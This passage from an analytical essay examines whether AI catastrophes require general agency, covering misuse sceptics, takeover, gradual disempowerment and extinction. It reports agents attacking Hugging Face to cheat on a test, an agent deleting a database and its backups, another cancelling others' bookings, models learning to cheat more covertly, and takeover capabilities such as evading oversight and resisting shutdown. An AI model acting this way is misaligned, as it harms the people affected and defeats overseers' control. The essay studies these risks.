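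Other parts of AI research are broader, because choosing a research direction requires judging which results to trust, what users will need and whether a test measures anything important. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, quoted in Noahpinion, nevertheless thinks AI research resembles the kind of mathematics at which AI suddenly became very good, because a persistent researcher can find many fairly easy improvements. If he is right, a system might automate most AI research with little understanding of people or politics. It would still need more breadth than a protein-structure predictor, but much less than a system trying to rule the world.

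A narrow tool could also leave the broad judgements to people. Drexler's specialised systems could tune algorithms and design chips while human researchers decided what to build. This arrangement could produce a general AI agent without using one. But the researchers would limit its speed, so it is a more convincing route to a general agent than to a sudden intelligence explosion.

#### Would better research tools make AI better at everything?

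Reed doubts that even fully automated research would quickly produce general superintelligence. He argues that AI systems become good at what they can practise, and that practice in most fields has to come from the real world. Programming is unusual because the internet holds an enormous amount of actual code, rather than only descriptions and advice, as it does for most other work. For example, Claude can write convincingly about strategy in the board game Dominion without being very good at playing it.

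Reed thinks more efficient learning would not solve this, because a system can't learn from data that don't exist. A research team in a sealed data centre could write tests of political skill, but without voters it couldn't find out whether the tests were any good. Even in programming, he notes, software maintainers would reject almost half of the code that automatic graders accept on one well-known test. AI that improved itself against such tests might only seem to approach superintelligence.

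Cunningham and colleagues' model allows for a similar result. It separates the narrow ability to improve algorithms from the broad abilities that matter to the economy. Only the narrow ability has to improve for the feedback to continue. The broad abilities might lag far behind if, for instance, developers lacked the data to train them.

An obvious reply is that an AI researcher might invent a system that learns very quickly from experience, and let it practise after it leaves the data centre. Reed answers that nobody could tell which learning method was best without testing it on a varied set of real problems. That is a good reason to doubt that a data centre would produce a fully trained superhuman politician. The argument is weaker for hacking, because a computer can set realistic problems and check the answers. AI companies also have access to real problems, since millions of customers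 already give their models problems to solve.

The research can also build on the leading models, which are already broad. Narrow skill in AI research could make them more reliable, cheaper to run and better at long tasks. For example, a tool with no training in diplomacy could improve the training of a model whose data includes thousands of books on the subject. So narrow research skill could plausibly contribute to a general agent, even if Reed is right that making one superhuman at everything would take much longer.

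### Would the result have to be an agent?

AI research doesn't have to produce agents. The same research tools could improve a general agent, a translator, or a system like Scientist AI that only answers questions. Drexler was right about this, and a company that wanted only tools could in principle use automated research to build better ones.

Developers choose what to improve, and many of them want agents. One of the measures they watch most closely is METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model can complete by itself. According to Clark, it rose from about 6 hours for a leading model in 2025 to about 12 hours for one in early 2026. A narrow optimiser that searched for training methods that raise this number would be searching for better agents, even if it had no other goal and no representation of what an agent is. The resulting agency would come from the target that people had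 set.

The AI systems that do the research are increasingly agents too. According to Raj, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform in August 2026. An automatic monitor checked each action before an agent carried it out, and blocked about one in 47,000. It made more than a billion decisions that month, so it blocked over 20,000 actions, though many may have been harmless. The company also flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week for further checks and passed only about 50 to people.

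Drexler expected basic AI research to need little human oversight, because its results would not directly affect the outside world. The Hugging Face breach makes this harder to believe, since those agents were taking an internal test when they attacked another company. Research agents could also influence later models. In *AI 2027*, an AI that does research has its own goals, and designs its successor to serve them instead of its developers' goals. A narrow optimiser couldn't scheme like this, but if it selected models by their test scores, it might favour ones that had learned to cheat.

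Automated research could be dangerous even if people kept control of every system it produced. InfoCom reports that Hinton and his co-authors also worry that a company or state could turn a small lead in AI into a decisive advantage, and that this prospect could start an international conflict. Such a conflict would not require an AI with goals of its own, because a rival might attack to prevent its enemy from getting so far ahead.

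If a narrow research tool helped produce a general agent that caused a catastrophe, the catastrophe would still have involved general agency, so this possibility can't refute the claim that only general agents could cause one. People often conclude from that claim that specialised tools should mostly be left alone. The possibility of such a tool weakens the case for that policy, because by the time the general agent existed, the tools that built it might be able to build many more.

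## How do those who doubt AI agency treat misuse?

People who doubt that AI systems will ever have goals of their own can still worry about terrorists using them. An AI system doesn't need goals to enable more people to carry out attacks, or to make those attacks more likely to succeed. Two long-standing critics of technological doom-saying accept this in Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* (2026). They see little evidence that AI agents act of their own volition, but think software can do terrible damage without being autonomous.

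Doubting that AI is *competent* is different from doubting that it has goals. A system that can't plan, or doesn't understand its task, would be little help in a long attack. So sceptics who expect misuse to fall short of catastrophe need a reason other than the lack of goals. They might think, for example, that the systems are too weak or that defences are strong.

### Marcus on mediocre AI

Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University and a prominent critic of language models, doubts both their goals and their competence, yet he takes misuse very seriously. In *AI risk ≠ AGI risk* (2023), he agreed with the computer scientist Yann LeCun that language models are an "off-ramp" on the road to AGI. His immediate worry was "mediocre AI", which is unreliable but widely used and increasingly connected to other software. He thinks power matters more than intelligence and often comes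 down to access, since a single idiot with the nuclear codes could in principle destroy the world.

Marcus thinks misuse could cause a catastrophe. He suggests that terrorists with language models, perhaps helped by AI-generated propaganda, could start a nuclear war or spread pathogens worse than COVID-19. A great many people could die, even if humanity survived. He says nobody knows how likely this is. In June 2023 he told AFP that he was not very concerned about extinction for now, because the scenarios were "not that concrete" (Jammot, *Human extinction threat 'overblown' says AI sage Marcus*).

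Marcus's position is consistent, since he never argues that a system without goals must be safe. But his own scenario isn't very concrete either, because he doesn't explain how an unreliable model would get a terrorist past the difficult steps. Unreliability is a problem for attackers too, as it was for the spies who used Claude in 2025. The example of the nuclear codes is a good reason to keep AI away from arsenals, but a terrorist with a chatbot doesn't have the codes. His argument works better for fraud, where a criminal can send a million bad emails and profit from the few that succeed.

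Gary Marcus wants governments to prepare even if he is right about the limits of language models. In *Hard-forked!*, a reply to the journalist Casey Newton, he writes that he would bet a lot on diminishing returns but "wouldn't bet the entire species on it". He favours a global treaty, partly because treaties take a long time to negotiate.

### Narayanan and Kapoor on resilience

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, expect AI to transform society over decades, about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk might be zero and further research could settle the question. They take misuse more seriously, writing that the risk of bioweapons is real and that terrorists will probably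 find some use for language models.

Those who doubt AI agency disagree with many safety researchers about where the main defences against misuse should be. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a model often lacks the context to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. An attacker who wants an employee's password might use AI to scan social media profiles and write a persuasive email. A marketing department might make the same requests, and nothing in them reveals the attacker's full plan, which is only in the attacker's own software. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather rely on email filters, browser warnings and staff training, which work whether a person or a machine wrote the email.

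This is convincing for phishing, where every step can look innocent, but less so for requests to make a dangerous virus spread more easily. Few people have a good reason to ask for that, so a model can refuse most such requests without turning away many legitimate users. Stephen Casper, a computer scientist who co-wrote a Harvard study of AI-enabled terrorism, is also more optimistic about safeguards for closed models. He says in Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (2026) that developers can make these models very, though not perfectly, secure against misuse by combining model training, filters and user monitoring. But he considers open-weight models, which anyone can download, hard to safeguard at all.

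Narayanan and Kapoor favour a policy they call resilience, which means preparing society to prevent or limit harm wherever the danger comes from. Examples include early warning systems, protection for whistleblowers and AI tools for network defenders. They oppose nonproliferation, which means keeping powerful AI in few hands, for instance by licensing developers or banning open-weight models. They argue that too many organisations already know how to build powerful models for nonproliferation to work, and that a world relying on a few models would be badly exposed if someone stole one or found a flaw in it.

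Their 2026 essay *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* compares AI with nuclear weapons. Nuclear nonproliferation is somewhat enforceable because a bomb needs enriched uranium, but they see no equivalent bottleneck for AI. They think restrictions would keep a dangerous ability out of general use for a few months at most, though they accept that a short delay can help if defenders use it to prepare. They also admitted in 2025 that making AI widely available would make a superintelligence harder to control, if one ever appeared.

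By October 2026 they said explicitly that AI could amplify catastrophic risks. *A big-tent or small-tent AI safety movement?*, on their site AI as Normal Technology, cites a 2019 report that warned of a respiratory pathogen killing 50 to 80 million people. It also accepts that cascading failures could bring down nearly the whole internet for a long time. They think policymakers are "drastically underinvesting" in protection. Narayanan sounded much more relaxed about catastrophic risks in his slides for a talk on *AI as Normal Technology*, where he wrote that "we have work to do but we're on track". They still regard warnings of existential risk from AI as sincere but wrong.

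### LeCun, Mitchell and Bender

LeCun's main answer to misuse is that defenders will have AI too. He expects them to win because their systems will be better, much as the police usually have more resources than criminals. He has also argued that written instructions are little help in making a biological weapon, because the laboratory work is hard. On this view, misuse can do harm but is unlikely to become a catastrophe while the defenders stay ahead. LeCun therefore wants developers to be free to publish open models and governments to regulate products rather than research.

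Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, joined LeCun at the 2023 Munk Debate in opposing the claim that AI research and development poses an existential threat. She thinks talk of extinction distracts from harms AI already causes, such as spreading disinformation and reproducing bias, and she wants governments to deal with those. Her case in the debate addressed only existential threats, so it doesn't rule out a lesser catastrophe.

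Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, objects to the idea that AI does anything by itself. In 2023, Marcus signed an open letter calling for a pause in AI development. Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell (not the Mitchell of the debate) responded in a statement that the harms come from what people and companies do with automated systems. They were concerned about exploited workers, data taken without permission, synthetic media and the concentration of power. They wanted companies to disclose how they build their systems and to be accountable for what those systems produce.

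People who doubt AI agency can easily account for a terrorist who uses a chatbot, because a person is responsible for the attack. But we can't work out how many people the attack could kill by deciding who is responsible. Bender and her co-authors have a good reason to hold companies accountable, and someone who expected catastrophic misuse could fully accept that reason.

### Are the reasons good enough?

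Marginal risk is the risk that AI adds beyond what attackers could already do with search engines, textbooks and older software. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in 2025 that bioterrorism is no more an AI risk than an internet risk, because information about bioweapons is already widely available online. The mid-2025 laboratory trial partly supports their claim, but language models helped novices much more on computer-based biology tasks than in the laboratory. If that advantage carries over to the laboratory as models improve, the comparison with the internet will no longer hold.

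Even a small marginal risk can be a large share of the total. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the yearly chance of a catastrophic biological attack is 0.1% without AI and 0.3% with it. AI then adds only 0.2 percentage points, but that is two-thirds of the total risk, even though attackers need the same materials and equipment as before.

Narayanan and Kapoor add that existing defences against bioterrorism will also work when attackers use AI. This is true of locks on laboratory doors, but another defence is that most would-be attackers lack the skill, and AI could supply it. The redesigned proteins that got past DNA screening show that AI can also weaken the physical controls Narayanan and Kapoor recommend.

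The argument that defenders have the advantage is strongest in computer security. Fuzzers, programs that find flaws in software by bombarding it with unusual inputs, have long been superhuman at this and free to download. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that fuzzers have helped defenders more than attackers, partly because defenders have better access to their own systems. In ChinaTalk's *Cyber Apocalypse, Now?*, the security researcher Joshua Saxe discusses why AI has so far also helped defenders more, and why the "cyber Pearl Harbor" predicted since the early 2000s never came.

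Defenders who find a flaw still have to install a repair. Narayanan and Kapoor say that schools, hospitals and power grids are at real risk, and that the move to AI won't be smooth by default. Defenders may also lack the best tools. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, Hugging Face couldn't use leading American models to defend itself because of limits on their cyber abilities, so it used Chinese open models instead (Platformer, *A big week for AI denialism*). This supports LeCun's case for open models, but it counts against his assumption that defenders will have the better AI. Defence is harder still in biology, because even when a new pathogen is found quickly, people still have to be vaccinated.

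Slow diffusion is a much weaker reason to worry less about misuse. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI will change the economy slowly because organisations have to build products, retrain staff and satisfy regulators. In their 2026 essay, they say this doesn't apply to misuse, since an attacker can skip these steps. Slow diffusion may make misuse worse, because a hospital can take years to adopt a defensive tool while a criminal can start using an offensive one immediately.

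Physical obstacles are probably the best reason to doubt that a chatbot could soon help a novice cause a pandemic. Attackers still have to get materials and equipment and do the laboratory work, and governments can make each of these steps harder. However, these obstacles don't apply to attacks carried out entirely in software, and they may shrink as robotic laboratories improve.

Resilience also has a political problem. Narayanan and Kapoor report that since 2009 at least 11 high-level panels have recommended ways to prepare for pandemics, and that governments never carried out most of the advice. The 2019 report estimated that adequate preparation would cost only $1 to $2 per person per year in most countries. Narayanan and Kapoor blame voters who reward relief more than prevention, and the American government's difficulty coordinating many agencies. If they are right, showing that resilience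 would work better than controls on models isn't enough, because governments may not build it. Controls that gain a few months may then be worth having despite their faults.

### What they made of the 2026 incidents

Few of these sceptics had said that AI agents were harmless, a claim that the incidents of 2026 made harder to defend. In *OpenAI’s disconcerting hack of HuggingFace*, written in July, Marcus took some comfort that the system had not set any high-level goals and was only trying to cheat on a test. He still called the breach a wake-up call and wanted the industry to slow down or pause, which he thought it would do only if companies were liable for the harm they caused.

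At the end of August, Marcus told PBS that the agents were "fundamentally not actually that smart" but became more dangerous in large numbers. He thought OpenAI had neglected basic isolation and monitoring, and he wanted safety standards that change with the technology, backed by criminal liability (Brangham and Norris, *Artificial intelligence agents going rogue fuel calls for regulation*). In *Dwarkesh Patels's wildly popular but dangerously misleading account* (2026), he attacked the podcaster for describing the agents as "secret AI civilizations" and quoted the neuroscientist Anil Seth, who thought such language misleading but agreed that the agents had done unexpectedly bad things.

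In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan write that they had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions, had paid too little attention to dangers during development and testing, and had underestimated how quickly AI could improve in particular fields such as hacking. They now think it plausible that AI agents will upset the balance between attack and defence in computer security.

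They nevertheless regard the breach as mainly a security failure, and say known methods would have prevented it. They want more investment in AI control, restricting and monitoring agents so that they can't do serious harm even if their training has failed. They also want companies to be liable for what their agents do. These proposals add to their earlier emphasis on defences outside the model, since the developer has to put many of the new safeguards around its own agents.

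John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, was more dismissive. In Hindustan Times' *‘Primarily a PR story’*, he called the breach "primarily a public-relations story". He accepted that language models are getting good at finding security flaws but noted that defenders can use the same ability, an argument close to LeCun's. The breach was real, though OpenAI may well have wanted its models to look powerful. Newton doubts in Platformer that any publicity was worth showing customers that the company had lost control of its models.

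Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026) make an argument much like Bender's in *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*. They warn that investigators who talk about "rogue" agents may end up building the company's defence for it, by drawing attention away from its managers' decisions. This is a good reason to choose words carefully in a courtroom, but it doesn't show that OpenAI's managers could predict or control what the agents would do.

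### Harm that nobody directed

People who worry about agents reply that a focus on misuse leaves out cases in which nobody meant any harm. In the Hugging Face breach, 700 agents attacked without anyone asking them to, which the misuse model doesn't account for because it assumes that attacks require willing attackers. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) stresses that no one had specifically authorised what the agents did in that breach and in similar incidents at Anthropic.

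AI agents can also cause harm that ordinary users didn't intend. Raghavan and Schneier (2026), in *AIs as Modern Genies*, describe an agent that ran into a problem during a routine task and deleted a company's database and all its backups. Another got its user into a full gym class by cancelling other people's reservations. Screening users for bad intentions would not have caught either case.

Narayanan and Kapoor's partial answer is that many defences work whatever the source of an attack. A server with no known flaw is as hard for a runaway agent to break into as it is for a spy. But some protections against misuse assume there is a criminal to find. Police can't deter an agent by threatening it with prison, and banning customers' accounts doesn't help when the agent is running inside the developer's own tests.

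The deeper disagreement is about how much warning people will get. Kapoor and Narayanan are reassured that the agents' behaviour became public while they were still far from causing serious harm and bad at hiding what they did. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, draws nearly the opposite conclusion in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026), a series of lectures introduced by the podcaster Rob Wiblin. According to Wiblin's summary, Christiano thinks the breach followed almost the same course as an attempted AI takeover would, and mainly lacked the ambition to take over completely and a view of humans as obstacles. He fears that a swarm of agents could try to overthrow a government as early as 2027.

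Christiano considers the risk of a takeover exceptionally high even with realistic policies, but his estimate depends on an untested forecast of much more capable agents. His evidence about training is a more immediate problem for Kapoor and Narayanan. When developers penalise a model for cheating, it sometimes learns to cheat more cleverly, so people may get less warning from the next generation of agents.

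## Which catastrophes still seem to need general agency?

Lasting outcomes are more likely to require general agency than sudden ones. A terrorist needs an attack to work only once, but an AI system that took control of the world would have to keep defeating everyone who tried to take it back. How much more likely depends on the outcome, because some kinds of damage last without any further action.

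### Mass death and collapse

At least two kinds of catastrophe seem capable of killing ten million people without an AI agent. A person could make a pathogen with a model's help, or leaders could start a nuclear war because they fear a rival's tracking tool. The tracking tool could be very narrow, but the help with a pathogen would probably come from a general model.

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) sorts six risks by features such as whether the harm is intended and whether humans or AI systems cause it. It classes attacks with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons as intended and caused by humans. The AI is dangerous in these attacks because it works well, so making it more reliable wouldn't help. The paper also mentions an earlier scheme that sorted catastrophes by the level of the AI, starting with narrow AI, and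 by whose agency caused them, with "no agency" as one option. Such schemes describe conceivable combinations without establishing how likely each one is.

Mass death could also make civilisation collapse, at least for a time. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* counts a collapse as irreversible only if humanity permanently loses the capacity for a viable civilisation, which need not have today's institutions or technology. If the survivors of a nuclear war took 300 years to rebuild, under quite different governments, they would still have recovered. *The AI Risk Spectrum* cites an argument that collapse without recovery is possible but extremely unlikely.

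A collapse is permanent only if something keeps survivors from rebuilding, which either an AI agent or a ruined climate could do. RAND researchers, quoted in The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), point out that a small population is also more vulnerable to the next natural disaster. General agency would make a permanent collapse more likely, but a collapse could also become permanent through bad luck.

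### When people seize power

In an AI-enabled coup, people supply the goal and AI replaces staff who might refuse orders. A democracy can also become a dictatorship more gradually.

According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, experts see a roughly 25% chance that two more of the world's eight largest democracies will become authoritarian by 2040 if AI progress is rapid. Without that condition, the median expert expects the number of authoritarian states among the ten largest economies to stay about the same. The difference suggests experts expect rapid progress to weaken democracy, but the forecasts don't show whether they expect this to happen through obedient robots, propaganda or mass unemployment.

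Countries have recovered from many dictatorships, and one that lasted for ever would probably need general agents to carry on after its founders died.

### Takeover and loss of control

People can lose control to AI systems by handing it over little by little, or the systems can take it by defeating whatever restrains them. "Takeover" usually means the second.

The International AI Safety Report 2026, an expert review of the evidence on AI risks, judged that today's systems can't cause a loss of control, according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026). Axios lists five things that AI would have to get much better at:

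- planning by itself over long periods
- hiding its actions
- evading oversight
- gaining access to real-world systems
- resisting attempts to shut it down

Researchers who assess this risk also look for skill at persuasion, cyberattacks and AI research, and for the ability to earn or seize money and computing power.

A narrow program can have some of these abilities. A computer worm that spreads to new machines faster than people can clean the infected ones resists shutdown in a crude way. But the worm can't detect that engineers are about to release a repair, so it can't try to delay them. A takeover would require AI to combine several of these abilities and change its plans as its opponents responded, which is why Carlsmith's premises about power-seeking assume planning and strategic awareness.

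The Hugging Face breach, which happened after the expert review, is strong evidence about agents' ability to plan and gain access, but much weaker evidence about their ability to evade oversight or resist shutdown, because OpenAI's monitoring was off and the agents made little effort to deceive people.

The review's judgement still seems right for those agents, though with less room for error than before. Hiding is particularly hard to assess because a system that was good at it would not appear to be doing it. Christiano is more alarmed. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quotes him as seeing "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term".

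### Losing influence gradually

People could also lose control without any AI system trying to take it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that institutions serve people partly because they depend on people. A government that relies on income tax has a reason to keep its workers healthy and educated, and it needs soldiers and police who will obey it. If AI companies paid most of the taxes and machines did most of the work, the government would lose little by neglecting its citizens. The companies could then use their wealth to lobby for laws that suited them, which would further reduce people's influence.

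David Krueger, who co-wrote the paper and runs the non-profit Evitable, likewise says in the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) that as AI automates more of the economy, "we are handing over more and more power to it".

This would take AI that could do most jobs, but thousands of separate systems could share the work, much like Drexler's services, and none would need a plan for the world. But delegating the work isn't enough by itself. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* counts people as permanently disempowered only if they lose every realistic means of regaining their influence. A tax office that replaces its staff with software can hire people again as long as somebody remembers how to do the work and ministers can still give the order.

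It is hard to see why people would *never* reverse the change if nothing was resisting them. Competition would discourage them, since a country that went back to slower human workers would fall behind countries that didn't. But people sometimes accept large economic losses together, as they did when they closed much of the economy during the COVID-19 pandemic. No society has yet lost power to its machines in this way, so the claim that the loss would be permanent is supported only by argument.

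Christiano described a similar process in *What failure looks like* (2019). In one half of the essay, AI makes society extremely good at pursuing measurable goals. Police might cut *reported* crime, for example, while people became less safe. Eventually the world would be too complicated for anyone to see what had gone wrong. In the other half, training happens to produce systems that seek influence and behave well until a crisis gives them an opportunity. Only that half needs AI agents with goals of their own, and they wouldn't have to share a plan from the start.

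In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Atoosa Kasirzadeh contrasts "decisive" risks, such as a sudden takeover by a superintelligence, with "accumulative" ones. In an accumulative catastrophe, smaller harms weaken society until a shock it would once have survived causes irreversible collapse. Examples of such harms in *The AI Risk Spectrum* include the erosion of shared knowledge, concentrated power, mass unemployment and dependence on machines.

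Accumulative risk is the risk that many smaller harms combine into a catastrophe. Narrow systems could cause some of these harms, since a surveillance program or a social media feed needs no understanding of the world. Accumulative risk may therefore be the best candidate for an existential catastrophe in which narrow AI plays a large part. The theory is very hard to test, though, because researchers still can't say how much feeds have changed people's attitudes, and a theory in which many small causes combine can explain almost any collapse afterwards.

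### Why extinction is harder than mass death

An attack that killed ten million people would leave more than 99.8% of the world's 8.2 billion people alive. According to *Extinction of the human species*, a catastrophe that caused extinction would have to kill virtually everyone across the wide range of environments where people live, leave any survivors unable to support themselves or have children, and succeed despite people's attempts to understand and respond to it.

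Reaching everyone may be harder than making a disease deadly. Suppose a disease reaches a share r of a population N and kills a share f of the people it reaches. Then

survivors = N × [(1 − r) + r × (1 − f)].

If the disease reaches 99.9% of people and kills 99.99% of those, about 9 million survive, of whom 8.2 million never caught it. Making the disease deadlier wouldn't affect those 8.2 million.

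#### RAND's attempt to find a way

RAND's *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025) examined whether AI could overcome such obstacles. Its team, a scientist, an engineer and a mathematician, hypothesized that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, then tried to find one. They considered only whether AI could cause extinction, not whether it would try. Michael Vermeer, the scientist on the team, explains their findings in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*.

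They found no plausible way for an AI to cause human extinction with nuclear weapons, even if it launched all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads. People are too numerous and dispersed for the explosions to hit everyone. The fires would produce less ash than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs, and there are too few warheads to irradiate all the usable farmland.

They considered a pandemic a plausible threat but couldn't determine whether it was likely. A pathogen that killed 99.99% of humanity would leave more than 800,000 people alive, and a few thousand might be enough for the species to recover. A combination of pathogens might come closer to killing everyone, but some communities would isolate themselves, and the AI would have to find another way to kill them.

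Ordinary climate change would leave some places habitable, but some industrial gases warm the planet far more than carbon dioxide does and last for hundreds or thousands of years. According to The Sociable, the RAND researchers called deliberately mass-producing these gases "a true extinction threat" but acknowledged that it was unclear how AI would be instrumental. This scenario, which came closest to refuting their hypothesis, may therefore not need AI.

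Vermeer's team concluded that an AI would need four things to succeed:

- the objective of causing extinction
- control of key physical systems, such as weapons or chemical plants
- the ability to persuade people to help and to hide what it was doing
- the ability to keep operating without people to maintain it

Operating without people is probably the most demanding requirement. An AI that killed the engineers who looked after it would soon lose its electricity, unless it could already run and repair power stations. It would then have to track down the survivors with nobody to direct it. Doing both takes competence across much of an industrial economy as well as agency. A human group could supply the objective, but its members would probably die before they could achieve it. Greenhouse gases are an exception, since they would keep warming the planet after everyone responsible was dead. But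 somebody would first have to produce them on an enormous scale without governments noticing and stopping production.

The requirement that an AI aim for extinction seems too strict. Vermeer says that none of his team's three scenarios could happen by accident, and that may be true. But an AI that already controlled the world and was indifferent to human survival could kill everyone as a side effect, for instance by changing the atmosphere to suit its factories.

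#### Taking control first

In *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*, the Existential Risk Observatory, a non-profit that warns about such risks, objects that conquerors seldom kill everyone. For example, the Netherlands surrendered after Germany bombed Rotterdam in 1940, killing 1,150 people, about 0.01% of the Dutch population. An AI that gained control in a similar way could cause extinction later, by any method and over any length of time.

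This is a good reason to regard takeover as the main route from AI to extinction. But the Dutch example makes conquest look too easy. Germany was also invading the Netherlands on the ground, and Allied armies drove the occupiers out five years later. An AI would have to hold every country at once, so that nobody outside could organise a rescue. Extinction by this route requires at least as much general agency as takeover does.

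### What experts find likely

Experts disagree about which kind of AI existential catastrophe is most likely. In a 2021 survey, Clarke, Carlier and Schuett asked researchers in AI safety and governance to assume that AI had caused an existential catastrophe, and to estimate how likely various scenarios were to have been the cause. These included a takeover by a single superintelligence, the scenarios in both halves of Christiano's essay, war and deliberate misuse. The researchers' estimates differed widely, most were very uncertain, and no scenario was a clear favourite. So even specialists in these risks did not agree that a single general agent was the main danger.

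In a larger series of surveys, AI Impacts asked AI researchers how likely such an outcome is. Its *FAQ* lists surveys in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. AI Impacts published the latest results in September 2026, but the researchers answered in December 2024, before the incidents of 2025 and 2026.

Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, describes a survey for which AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 email addresses of researchers who had published at leading venues. About 10% responded, and the analysis included 1,580 of them. The median researcher gave a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, up from 5% in 2023. The mean was about 18%, and about a quarter of researchers gave at least 25%.

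People with strong opinions may have been more likely to respond, and AI Impacts thinks researchers at the leading companies were probably underrepresented. A bigger problem here is that the survey combined extinction with disempowerment. A researcher who feared a dictator with obedient robots could have given the same answer as one who feared a paperclip maximiser. The 10% figure is therefore a reason to take existential risk seriously, but it isn't evidence that the risk comes from general agents.

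The researchers' forecasts of when AI will be broad enough also depend heavily on how the question is worded. They gave even odds that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, but when asked about automating every *occupation*, they gave even odds by 2098. Gradual disempowerment requires AI to take over most jobs, so the two answers imply very different amounts of time to prevent it.

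People inside the companies sometimes give higher estimates. Evan Hubinger, who works on AI safety at Anthropic, said on X that he saw a greater than 10% chance of extinction from AI within a decade, the Los Angeles Times reports. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, a Czech news report, describes interviews with 12 current and former employees of leading AI companies. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the chance of extinction at about half. The interviews' organisers admit that their sample isn't representative, since they recruited through their own contacts and safety researchers were overrepresented.

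### What each outcome needs

In the table, "required" means no convincing route to the outcome avoids the property. "Helpful" means the property makes the outcome easier, but something else could take its place. "Not needed" means the outcome could happen without it. Several AI systems together could supply the breadth and agency. The entries are judgements, and the ones about permanent outcomes rest on the least evidence.

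| Outcome | Breadth | Agency | Human direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten million deaths | Helpful: it can replace experts an attacker lacks, but a narrow tracking tool could provoke a war | Helpful: an agent can carry out more of the steps, but a person can plan them | Helpful: people can supply the goal and do physical work, but a capable agent might manage without them |
| Irreversible collapse | Helpful: it allows damage to many systems at once | Helpful: an agent could keep preventing recovery, but so could lasting environmental damage | Helpful: people could start it, but smaller harms might also accumulate without a plan |
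| Seizure of power by people | Helpful: it replaces more of the staff who could refuse, but one hacking tool might decide a coup | Helpful: replacement officials have to plan, but human supporters could do this | Required: the rulers supply the goal |
| Takeover by AI | Required: people can resist in many different ways | Required: the AI has to plan around their resistance | Not needed: the AI can pursue a goal nobody intended |
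| Gradual, permanent loss of human influence | Required: AI has to replace people across most of the economy | Helpful: agents can replace managers and officials, but they need no common plan | Not needed: people choose to delegate, but nobody has to intend the result |
| Extinction caused by AI | Required: AI has to reach dispersed survivors and maintain itself without people | Required on most routes: something has to keep overcoming survivors' responses, unless the damage lasts and reaches everyone by itself | Not needed: an AI in control could cause it deliberately or as a side effect |
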